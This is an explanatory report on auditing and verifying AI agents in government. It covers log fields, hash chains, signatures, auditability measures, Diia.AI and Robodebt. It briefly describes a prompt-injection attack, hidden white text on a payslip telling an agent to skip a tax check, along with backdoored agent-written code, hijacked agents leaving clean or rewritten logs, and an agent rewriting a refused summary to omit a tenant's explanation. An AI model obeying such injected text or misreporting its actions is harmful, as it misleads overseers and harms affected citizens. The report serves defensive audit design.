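# Auditing and verifying AI agents used by public bodies

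## What AI agents do for public bodies and what has to be checked

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions through tools with limited human direction. A tool is any outside capability the model can call on, such as a database search, an email system or a payment ledger. Public bodies have begun to use agents to issue documents and notify people of fines, and suppliers offer agents for more demanding paperwork. Auditing an agent means using trustworthy evidence to work out afterwards what it did and whether the law allowed it. Verifying an agent means checking that the agent, the people directing it and the code it writes are what the public body believes them to be.

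The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several coordinated agents divide up a task and pursue it over a long period. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent in nearly the same words but uses "agentic AI" less consistently. The term covers a single agent in the body of the guide but only groups of agents in the glossary. This inconsistency does little harm while an office runs one agent, but it matters more once that agent hands work to others, because each handover adds another step between the office and the action it must answer for.

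### Agents, chatbots and older automation

A chatbot only produces text. GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers questions about British public services. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions over 18 months of pilots, on subjects from tax to visas. A wrong answer about benefits may cost the reader money but doesn't change any official record, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake will already have entered it in the file.

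Governments have also automated decisions for decades with programs that apply fixed rules. A rule such as "if declared income exceeds the limit, stop the payment" always gives the same result for the same input, and an auditor who finds an error in it can list every case it affected. An agent works out its steps as it goes. Given the same goal twice, it may query its databases in a different order or weigh a letter differently, and no line of code contains the reason. Agents can help public bodies with work that nobody managed to reduce to rules, such as reading a landlord's letter. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes automation as expanding from single tasks to whole workflows, such as eligibility assessment, fraud detection and permit issuance. These workflows cut across agencies, so the records of one decision may be spread over several systems with different owners.

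A city's housing-benefit office might use an agent to check claims. When a tenant's claim comes up for review, the agent reads the form and the attached papers, including a lease and payslips. It queries a tax database and finds earnings higher than the tenant declared. It then sends a benefits officer a summary and asks for approval to suspend the payment. The officer approves, the agent changes the payment record, and the payments stop. Because comparing payslips with tax data is slow, the agent also writes a small program to speed up the check, and the office uses it on later claims. The office is the Operator, the body in whose name and on whose instructions the agent acts. The company that supplies the model, and may be able to change it, is the Provider.

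Agents can do this work with more or less autonomy. The Government of Canada distinguishes four levels, using scheduling a meeting as an example. The right-hand column below applies the same levels to the city.

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Checking a housing-benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | The agent flags a mismatch in income; an officer does everything else |
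| 2. Semi-autonomous | The system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | The agent prepares the suspension; an officer approves it |
| 3. High autonomy | On a general instruction to arrange a meeting next week, the system books it under delegated permissions, logs its actions and notifies the user | The agent suspends the payment and informs the officer |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | The system monitors people's availability, proposes or carries out changes within set limits, and passes exceptions to a person | The agent monitors tax data, suspends and restores payments within set limits, and refers unusual cases |

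The scale fits single actions better than whole systems. The city's agent works at level 3 when it queries the tax database without asking anyone, and at level 2 when it suspends a payment. An agent's level in practice can also differ from its level on paper. Canada's guide warns that staff under work pressure may start to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. An officer who approves every suspension within seconds has in effect moved the agent up to level 3.

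### Use in government in 2026

Named services are better evidence of how governments use agents than adoption surveys, and they suggest more modest use. FedTech (2026) reports that 82% of government organisations have deployed agents, but that figure comes from research by the firm IDC for Salesforce, which sells agents, and it does not show what the agents have permission to do. The OECD cautions in its own survey of the field that adoption is not the same as maturity.

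Ukraine's Diia.AI is an AI agent in the state's portal and app for public services. It launched on the portal in September 2025. Users could ask in plain language for an income certificate and receive it by email and in their personal account. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the agent and had obtained just over 6,000 certificates through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). That is about three certificates per hundred users, so most people probably used the agent as a chatbot.

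The agent became available in the mobile app on 14 May 2026. In *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation listed three functions: residency certificates for adults, the same for children, and notices of traffic fines with a payment link. The ministry said the agent was still in open beta. It later said that 3 million people had used the app's agent in the first month, as EconoTimes reported in *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). Like the earlier figure, this counts users rather than completed services. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), also describes an agent that delivers services, but Ukraine's national contact point submitted it, so it is weak as independent confirmation.

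Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model, so the ministry is the Operator and Google is the Provider. The agent's tasks are narrow. A certificate restates facts the state already holds, and for a fine the agent sends the link and the citizen decides whether to pay. The imagined city's agent is hard to audit because it can withhold money from people, and the ministry's description gives Diia.AI no such power.

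Other named projects are at earlier stages. In January 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a pilot of a GOV.UK assistant for job seekers. Its engineers were to work with civil servants so that the British government could eventually maintain the system itself. Google released agents for government paperwork in preview, meaning early access before general release, in October 2026. GadgetBond's *Google introduces Gemini for government services in preview* (2026) shows agents for finding and redacting documents under freedom-of-information law. Australia's tax office and benefits agency are preparing for agents, as Information Age reported in *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026), but the country's Digital Transformation Agency still only expects a move from experimentation to active use. GOV.UK Chat is already in service as a feature of the GOV.UK app, according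 to the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), but it is a chatbot rather than an agent.

Members of the public use AI agents too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in submissions to government, mostly by making text easier to produce. Such a surge may tempt an office to buy its own agent. But the surge is a problem of capacity and fair access, and an office can face it even if it hasn't delegated any decisions to AI.

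### Why public use differs from private use

A shop whose agent wrongly cancels orders will lose customers to other shops, but the tenant in the city cannot switch to another provider. Members of an OECD working group make the broader point in *Governing with agentic AI* that governments control access to benefits, licences, emergency services and justice, and so shape people's lives in ways few other organisations do. Because competition does not remove bad public agents, checks are needed to catch them.

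By law, a private firm may broadly do whatever is not forbidden, but a public office needs a legal power for what it does, usually from a statute. If the statute lets "an officer" suspend a housing payment, an agent's suspension may be unlawful even if it is accurate, because an officer did not make it. Canada's guide touches on this where it calls for staff to understand the limits on agents "under existing authorities".

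People can usually demand reasons for a decision against them and appeal it. The office must therefore be able to explain why a particular tenant's payment was suspended, perhaps many months later. A 99% accuracy rate across all claims doesn't show whether that suspension was correct. Public bodies must also keep records and produce them for auditors and courts. The Government of Canada applies this duty to agents' logs, including the duty to preserve material for litigation. It warns that an office may fail its transparency obligations if it can't observe, explain or reproduce what a system did. A private company might reasonably delete such logs after a month to save money, but the housing-benefit office could need them for an appeal that begins after that.

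### The evidence an auditor works with

If the tenant appeals, the reviewer will start with the log, which lists each event and its time: the agent queried the tax database at 10:02, asked for approval at 10:04, and suspended the payment at 10:31. But a log is an ordinary file, and someone with the right access can edit it.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, reveals such an edit. It is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one digit produces a completely different string. If the formula is well designed, it is infeasible to construct another file with the same fingerprint. A reviewer who has the fingerprint of Monday's log can compute it again on Friday to check whether the log has been altered, but can't learn from it who made the change or what the log contained before.

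Engineers use digital signatures to establish who issued a file. The signer combines the file with a secret key to produce a mark, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the mark came from that secret key and that the file is unchanged. The signature does not prove that the file's contents are true. If the agent signs an entry stating that the officer approved the suspension, the signature proves that the agent's key signed the entry, but the officer may never have seen the request.

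An access token is a string of characters that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. The city's agent uses one to access the tax database. Like a hotel key card, the token gives access only to certain areas, expires after a limited time, and works for whoever holds it. A log of tokens therefore records which token was used, but not who used it.

Prompt injection targets the agent itself, using instructions hidden in material it reads to change what it does. For example, someone could use white text on a payslip to tell the agent to treat the income as verified and skip the tax check. An officer would not see the text, but the agent might follow it because the model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

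*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that officials often use interchangeably. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for accountability. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened and reach a verdict. In the city, the reviewer audits after the appeal arrives, but the office had to make the system auditable before the agent touched the claim, because a reviewer can at best partly recover evidence that nobody kept.

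Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their argument depends on a third possible verdict besides compliance and violation, which is that the evidence cannot show whether the agent complied. Suppose an officer must approve every suspension in advance. If the log has no field for approvals, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the agent kept the rule, however many entries it has about other matters. Auditability is still needed when a government names someone to take the blame. Canada's guide places final accountability on a designated human owner even when the agent acts by itself, but that owner can give little account of a suspension without a way to find out whether it was lawful.

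### Three questions about one suspended payment

The city needs to answer three questions, each through a separate layer of checking, and answering any two does not settle the third. The first is what the agent decided and whether the decision was lawful. The second is who is responsible for the agent and who controls it. The third is whether the city can trust the code the agent wrote.

The suspension can be unlawful even if the office owns the agent, no outsider has interfered and the new program is flawless. For example, the tax database may show last year's earnings from a job the tenant has since lost, while the benefit rules count current income.

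A public body can lose control of an agent even when every decision is correct. For example, a former contractor may still have a working access token and use it to choose which claims the agent reviews. Every suspension is justified by the facts and approved by an officer, and the program contains no errors, but one landlord's tenants are reviewed month after month while others never are. The office is still responsible for the agent even though someone else is steering it, and a reviewer who reads the files one at a time will find nothing wrong.

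The code can also fail even when the agent decided lawfully and was under the office's full control. For example, the program might treat weekly wages as monthly ones. Worse, it may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by an attacker, such as a line that skips the check for one bank account. The agent's log will correctly record that the agent wrote a program and that the program passed its tests. The program then runs without the agent, so the suspensions it causes may never appear in the agent's log.

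These failures can occur separately, but one can also conceal another. For example, an intruder who controls the agent may be able to rewrite its log, so that a reviewer finds a record of a lawful decision that was never made. Nian and colleagues therefore treat the integrity of the evidence as the foundation for every other part of an audit.

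## Recording what an agent did

The line "10:31, payment suspended" in the city's log records the last step of a longer process. An AI model produces text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as "suspend payment" with a claim number and a reason. The model cannot change a payment record by itself, so other software decides whether to carry out the request. A reviewer can later judge the suspension only from what that software recorded during the process.

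### From tool request to stored entry

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a system that sits between agents and their tools. Software wrapped around each tool intercepts the call and sends it to a policy decision point, a service that compares calls with the organisation's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "approval required". The service first confirms that it has the current version of the rules. It then looks up how often the agent has made similar calls and evaluates the rules with two separate programs that must agree. Next, it checks that the agent still has the authority it needs, that nobody has switched it off and that any required approval exists. Finally, it stores an entry with its decision and returns the decision only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk.

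In the city, the model requests the suspension at 10:04. The office's rules require an officer's approval, so the service returns "approval required" and the agent sends the officer its summary. The officer approves at 10:30. The agent repeats the call, the service finds the approval and allows the call, and the payment system stops the payment at 10:31. The table below lists what each step must record. Most of the fields come from Shaw's system or from *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a common format for agents' logs. The approval row requires more than Sharif's format does because of the city's own rule.

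| Step | In the city | Fields to record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model asks to suspend the payment on a claim | Agent and version, model, session, tool, details of the request, time |
| Interception | Software around the payment tool holds the call | A unique number for the call; the component that wrote the entry |
| Policy check | The decision service applies the office's rules | Version of the rules, result of each rule, decision |
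| Approval | An officer reads the summary and approves | Who received the request, who answered and in what capacity, what they saw, the answer, time |
| Execution | The payment system stops the payment | Result or error, time, link to the entry that authorised the action |
| Storage | The log takes in the entry | Place in the sequence, fingerprint of the previous entry, signature |

When an agent refers a decision to a human, Sharif's format requires the entry to name the person or system the agent asked, but naming the human who then intervened is optional. An office could therefore follow the format in full and still have no record of who approved a suspension. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, proposed the format in an individual draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has not adopted it.

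When the software writes an entry also matters, because an entry written after a suspension shows that the payment stopped but not that anyone checked the rules first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's August 2026 revision therefore calls for two linked entries whenever an agent changes outside data, one recording the decision before the action and one recording the result afterwards. An office that keeps only the earlier entry may record suspensions that never happened. In 70 test runs, most with a deliberate fault in the database, the network or another component, Shaw found that 4,548 decisions (3.6% of the total) arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting, which it does after two seconds. If the tool does not act when a decision is late, the log shows an allowed action that never took place.

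An office must also choose what happens when the log is unavailable. Shaw's decision service then gives no decision, and the software around the tool either refuses the call ("fails closed") or runs it and marks it as unchecked ("fails open"). The system fails open by default. Failing closed is safer for suspensions, since the tenant keeps receiving money until the log works again. But refusing a call that restores a payment could leave a tenant without rent money during an outage, so an office might reasonably choose different settings for the two actions.

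An agent that writes its own log can omit or alter entries about itself. Sharif permits self-written logs for agents with little or no verified identity, but otherwise recommends that a separate component, such as the software that intercepts the calls, write the entries and sign them with its own key.

### Five conditions for a verdict

A log with all these fields may still have too many gaps to support a finding. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the finding, arguing that a defensible one has five parts: the action, the context in which it took place, whether it complied with a stated rule, who is responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part depends on a separate condition, which has two measures.

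| Condition | Question about the suspension | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | Action coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields kept for the actions that do appear |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | Phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the log shows. Gap burden: total steps or time in the missing phases |
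| Checkable policy | Did it follow the rules? | Decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle. Detection delay: time from a violation to its discovery |
| Attributable responsibility | Who must answer for it? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions traceable back to whoever set the task. Chain depth: average number of links recovered |
| Intact evidence | Can the reviewer trust the log? | Integrity strength: four levels, from editable to signed. Verification cost: time needed to check the log |

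Fidelity is separate from coverage because a log can have an entry for every action without enough detail to show what the agent did. An entry that reads "tax database queried" counts towards coverage, but without the query and the result, a reviewer cannot tell which year's earnings the agent saw.

The condition on the whole run concerns what happened around the action. Suppose one officer refused the suspension at 10:10, the agent rewrote its summary without the tenant's explanation, and a second officer approved the new version at 10:30. If the log contains only the approval and the suspension, a reader would not learn of the refusal or the rewrite. Phase coverage falls when the refusal is missing, but it doesn't reflect how much of the run is missing. A log that lacks one phase in ten scores 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand. Gap burden measures the amount missing.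 Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open and suggest that logs may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

An action is fully attributed only if the record traces it from the software that executed it back to the person or office that set the task. Signed delegation tokens can supply some of these links. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), a draft by Kühlewind, Birkholz and others, reports that existing audit tools often capture isolated events and do not consistently show how authority passed from one party to another.

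Under this definition, a run is auditable if coverage, fidelity, both phase measures, decidability, attribution completeness and integrity strength all meet thresholds the organisation has set. The other three measures describe how slow or laborious an audit will be and do not affect whether the run is auditable. A strong score on one measure cannot make up for a failure on another. This suits public decisions, because even a perfectly detailed log is of little use to a tribunal if anyone could have edited it. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they argue only informally that five conditions are enough.

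### Forty actions and one missing field

Suppose in one morning the city's agent takes 40 actions that matter under the office's rules, including database queries, requests for approval, suspensions and letters. The log has entries for 36 of them, so action coverage is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9. If each entry keeps four of the five fields needed to reconstruct what the action did, record fidelity is 0.8. The four missing actions do not lower fidelity, because it is an average over recorded actions only.

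Coverage gives every action the same weight. If the agent made four suspensions that morning and those are the four actions missing from the log, coverage is still 0.9, but the log contains no action that hurt a tenant. It therefore makes sense to compute coverage separately for the most serious actions. The office also needs another source for the total of 40 actions, since the log lists only 36. For suspensions, the payment system's records can supply the true number.

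If no entry identifies the approver, a reviewer cannot confirm that the rule "no suspension without an officer's approval" was followed. An entry may carry the status "approved", but that approval could have come from an officer, a temporary worker without the authority to give it, or the agent itself.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule can be decided from a log only if every field needed to decide it survives in at least one entry bearing on that rule. The city's rule fails this test because deciding it requires the approver's identity, which appears in none of the 36 entries. Adding the four missing actions in the same format would raise coverage to 1.0, but the rule would still be undecidable.

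Without the approver's identity, auditors also cannot check any other rule that depends on it, such as a rule that officers may not decide their relatives' claims or that two different officers must approve a large suspension. If three of the office's ten rules need this field, the decidability rate cannot exceed 0.7, however many entries the log holds. The office can fix this by adding the field to the log's format before the agent starts work.

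The proof is short because the conclusion is close to the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues do not present it as a deep result. A reviewer can sometimes manage without a field. For example, a complete log that showed no approval at all before a suspension would be enough to establish a violation. A reviewer cannot draw this inference from the city's log, because any of the four missing actions might have been the approval. The proposition also applies only to the log. The officer's email or the office's login records might still show who approved the suspension, although the reviewer would then depend on evidence that nobody designed for that purpose.

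### Four strengths of integrity

All of this assumes that no one has changed the entries since the software wrote them. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, the log is append-only, meaning that the system accepts new entries but lets no one delete or reorder old ones, though nothing ties the content of one entry to the next. At level 2, a hash chain links the entries, and at level 3 they also carry digital signatures. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected their records in a way that would reveal tampering.

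In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The software computes an entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint also depends on all earlier entries. The chain below uses invented four-character fingerprints. Real ones made with SHA-256, the formula that both Shaw and Sharif use, are usually written as 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
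|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent queried the tax database | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:04, agent asked for approval | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 10:31, agent suspended the payment | b93a | 40d8 |

Suppose someone changes the time in entry 2 from 10:04 to 10:34, so that the agent appears to have asked for approval only after the suspension. When a reviewer recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2, the result is, say, 5f27 instead of b93a. Entry 3 still contains b93a, so the fingerprints don't match and the reviewer knows where to look.

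A careful forger would also put 5f27 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's fingerprint. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would no longer end in 40d8. Only someone who had kept a copy of 40d8 elsewhere could notice. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, acknowledges the same limit in a system for recording agents on personal computers, because someone with full control of the machine could stop the recording program, change the stored data and rebuild the whole structure. The city could guard against its own administrators by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening.

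Signatures make forgery harder, because the forger also needs the secret key. They let a tribunal check the entries without relying on the office's computers. But if the key is stored on the same machine as the log, an intruder who takes over that machine may obtain both.

Checking one entry in a chain means working through the entries before it, which concern other people's claims. Zhang instead arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, where pairs of fingerprints are combined into new ones until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. A short list of fingerprints can then prove that an entry belongs to the log. In a log of 10,000 entries, that proof took up 448 bytes. The housing office could use such a proof to show a tribunal one tenant's entry without handing over everybody else's.

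### What a chain cannot show

Cutting entries from the end of a chain leaves the remaining links intact. Shaw demonstrated this by setting a database to confirm entries before they reached the disk and then crashing it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, and every chain still passed verification. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness in a signed log. The log's checks caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been.

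Two measures can narrow the gap, one for accidental loss and one for deliberate deletion. To guard against accidents, the recorder can wait until an entry is saved to disk before it answers. Shaw tested this setting with 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of injected fault, and found no delivered decision missing from the log. The tests ran on one laptop and Shaw built both the system and the checker, but the checker did detect the losses in a deliberately weakened version. Waiting for the disk does not stop an administrator from deleting entries on purpose. Sharif's format ends each session with an entry that gives the number of records and a fingerprint covering all of them. This helps reveal such deletions, provided that the office stores a copy of the fingerprint elsewhere.

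A chain also cannot reveal actions that never reached the recorder, such as suspensions by the agent's payslip program if it writes directly to the payment database. Shaw's results do not cover this case because the tests assume that every call passes through the decision service. To find such actions, the office has to compare the log with records that the agent does not produce. Checking the log each month against the payment system's list of suspensions would catch the missing ones.

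A chain preserves a false entry, such as an approval that no officer gave, just as well as a true one. A hijacked agent can also leave a log that shows nothing wrong. The best defence is to take each fact from the system closest to it, so that the approval comes from the officer's own login and the suspension from the payment system. An intruder would then have to create consistent false records in several systems.

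### Evidence from scans, runtime checks and lost logs

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results, on checks made before, during and after an agent's run. They present these results as evidence that ordinary agent software is poorly prepared for audits and that better preparation is feasible.

Engineers can check an agent's code for weaknesses before deploying it. *Agent Audit* (2026), by Haiyue Zhang, Yi Nian and Yue Zhao, presents a scanner that searches Python code and configuration files for unsafe data flows, exposed credentials and excessive privileges, without running the agent. In six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

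The scan counted possible security flaws, and Nian and colleagues infer from them that the projects are unlikely to keep trustworthy evidence. Nobody measured the logs themselves, but the inference is plausible because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to alter the log. The count may also overstate the number of real flaws. Only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, points out that a flaw found by reading code may be impossible to trigger in a running agent, and reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a platform for building agents.

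The evidence on runtime checks is more direct. Aegis, a system by Aojie Yuan, Zhiyuan Su and Yue Zhao, intercepts tool calls much as Shaw's decision service does and keeps a signed hash chain. According to Nian and colleagues, it stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set, including prompt injection and data theft, before they had any effect. It raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

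The test included only 48 attacks, which researchers chose rather than sampled at random. Even with a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. A real attacker could also study the system and adapt. If an office's agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day, and those calls resembled the ones in the test, false alarms would hold up about 120 of them. Aegis also reliably records only the immediate executor of an action, so the recorded chain of authority behind a suspension might still be incomplete.

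Other measurements support the claim that recording is fast. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 2.7 milliseconds of added delay per execution, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured about 0.17 milliseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call. Shaw's service took a median of 28 milliseconds at 20 decisions per second. The systems can't be ranked by these figures because they do different amounts of work on different machines, but all the delays are small compared with a model call that lasts seconds. Volume is a tighter limit than delay. Because each entry in a chain must wait for the one before it, Shaw's laptop could sustain only about 58 decisions per second for one organisation before delays grew, and far fewer when the database responded slowly. This limit would rarely affect a city office, but a national benefits agency would probably need several chains.

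In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether text alone can show which agent wrote each part when the log is missing. Each agent receives a secret key that shifts its word choices too slightly for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys can slide a window along the text, score each stretch against every key and mark where the best match changes. With four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two general AI models given the same text without keys stayed below 33%. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to the task, reached up to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from watermarking in general rather than from this particular method.

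Identifying the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. With all names removed from the transcripts, the method found the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the marks. This might help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would be wrong about three times in four, so it could not support a finding against anyone. The agents must also carry the marks from the start, which an office that rents its model could hardly arrange without the Provider. Heavy rewriting wears the marks away, and the study did not test deliberate forgery. The most important limitation is that the method only identifies who wrote a text. If the city's log were lost, it might show which agent drafted the letter to the tenant, but not whether an officer approved the suspension.

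The three tools come from overlapping authors. Yue Zhao is an author of all three and of *Auditable Agents*, Yi Nian worked on the scanner and the text-marking method, and Aojie Yuan worked on Aegis. Nian and colleagues disclose this overlap, call for independent replication, and acknowledge that they have not fully audited any single system. The studies by other groups strengthen the case that tamper-evident recording is practical, but they do not test whether reviewers reach better verdicts when all five conditions are in place.

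For organisations that want to compare systems now, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure with a question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs go missing. On their sample card, Aegis has the highest level for integrity, but only a partial chain of responsibility and no built-in way to recover from lost logs.

### Volume, personal data and retention

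To judge the suspension, a reviewer needs not only a list of events but also the payslips and tax data that the agent saw and the summary that the officer saw. *Proof of Execution* estimates that including such material can make the event log 10 to 100 times larger for agents that read long documents. If the city's entries for a year take up 10 gigabytes, adding the documents could bring the total to between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte. Most offices can afford that much storage. The harder problem is that the material contains details of people's wages, leases and family circumstances.

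Sharif deals with this by banning raw inputs and outputs from the log and storing only their fingerprints. A reviewer can compute the fingerprint of a payslip that is still in the tenant's file and confirm that the agent read that document, but if the payslip is gone, the fingerprint doesn't reveal its contents. A log in this format would therefore score poorly on record fidelity by itself. Sharif allows offices to keep the raw material in a separate system with stricter access, linked to the log by entry number, and an office that decides on benefits can hardly do without such a system.

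Fingerprints also give personal data only limited protection. Although nobody can reverse the formula, anyone can apply it to a list of guesses and look for a match. If an entry contains a fingerprint made from a tenant's monthly income alone, an employee could compute the fingerprints of every whole amount from 0 to 10,000 and find the match in well under a second. Sharif therefore treats entries as potentially containing personal data even when they hold only fingerprints. Longer inputs are safer unless the employee already knows most of their contents.

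Sharif recommends that records in this format identify an officer by a pseudonym or a role instead of a name. A role such as "benefits officer" protects staff but makes the city's approval rule hard to check, because a reviewer cannot confirm that a real officer with the necessary authority gave the approval. A pseudonym works better if the office keeps a protected register that links it to a person.

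Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, but EU data protection law sometimes lets people require the erasure of their data, with exceptions for legal duties and public tasks. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a replacement entry that keeps the original's number, time and fingerprint but destroys its content. The verification software then accepts the break. This preserves the order of events, but a dishonest administrator could also use a tombstone to make the removal of an inconvenient entry look legitimate. An office that uses tombstones should at least record who authorised each one and check whether they are concentrated in disputed cases.

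How long the office should keep its records depends on how long someone may need them. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, twice the minimum in the EU's AI Act, but a dispute over benefits may reach a court years after the suspension. The office has to keep every version of the rules and the public keys for its signatures, as well as the log entries and captured documents. An entry showing that a claim passed version 14 of the rules means little if nobody kept version 14, and a signature can't be verified without the matching public key.

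### Signatures that must outlast their cryptography

Signed logs that are kept for years face a risk that short-lived messages largely avoid. A court in 2034 may have to rely on a signature made in 2026. If researchers break the signature method in the meantime, a forger could create an entry in 2034, date it 2026 and sign it convincingly. Genuine entries would then lose much of their value as evidence, because the court could no longer tell them from forgeries.

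AI models can now help researchers find such weaknesses, and newer designs are not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The attack does not currently affect any production system, but an office choosing a method for records that must last a decade has reason to prefer an established standard and to make sure it can replace the method later.

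An office can sign old logs again with a stronger method, but it has to do so while the original signatures are still trustworthy because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a later signature cannot certify that nobody changed the log before the signing. Depositing the logs' fingerprints with an outside archive gives further protection. As long as the fingerprint formula remains secure, a forger who had broken the signature method would still have to produce entries that match the deposited fingerprints. Since an office cannot predict which method will fail, the most useful preparation is an inventory of the signature method and key that protect each log, so that it knows which logs to sign again first.

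## Reviewing an agent's decisions from the record

A reviewer with a complete and well-protected log can establish that the city's agent queried the tax database at 10:02 and that an officer approved the suspension at 10:30. To judge whether the office was entitled to stop the payment, the reviewer also needs the legal rule the office applied, in the version in force that day, and the facts it relied on, including which year's earnings the database returned. The reviewer must also have the office's reasons, which connect the facts to the rule, and the tenant's reply to those reasons.

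A tenant can reply only to specific reasons. If the only reason given is "your income exceeds the limit", the tenant cannot tell whether to dispute the amount, the period or the limit. With a letter showing that the tax office reported earnings of 2,400 a month from a named employer, that the limit is 1,900, and that the deciding office assumed the job was continuing, a tenant who lost that job in March can see that the assumption is wrong and send in the dismissal letter. Better logging would not have revealed the job loss, because the deciding office's systems had no record of it.

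### Robodebt: a correct calculation under an unlawful rule

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt.

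A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Averaged over the year, the A$13,000 comes to A$500 a fortnight. The software would therefore calculate A$500 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in all. An auditor who checked every step would find the arithmetic correct, but the law based the benefit on a person's income in each fortnight, which an annual average does not prove.

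In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 the same court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

A government lawyer had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals held that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with debts did not learn of the ruling.

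The housing office would repeat the mistake if its agent divided last year's earnings by twelve and treated the result as current income. Its log could still meet all five of Nian and colleagues' conditions, and every suspension would comply with the office's own rule. The office should therefore keep each version of its rules with the statutory provision that authorises it and any legal advice about it. It should also re-examine every similar case when it loses an appeal.

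### Duties to explain in Canada and the EU

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or "a related assessment" about a client, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign the final decision. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions covered at about 97, all federal, and names the Canada Revenue Agency as an exception.

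Before launch, a department must rate the system's impact from level I (brief and reversible) to level IV (irreversible) and publish the result. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. At the higher levels, anyone refused a benefit must receive a plain-language explanation with the decision, but at the lowest level a published explanation of common results is enough. These terms come from the text before the June 2025 amendments. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, those amendments strengthened transparency, senior-level accountability and testing.

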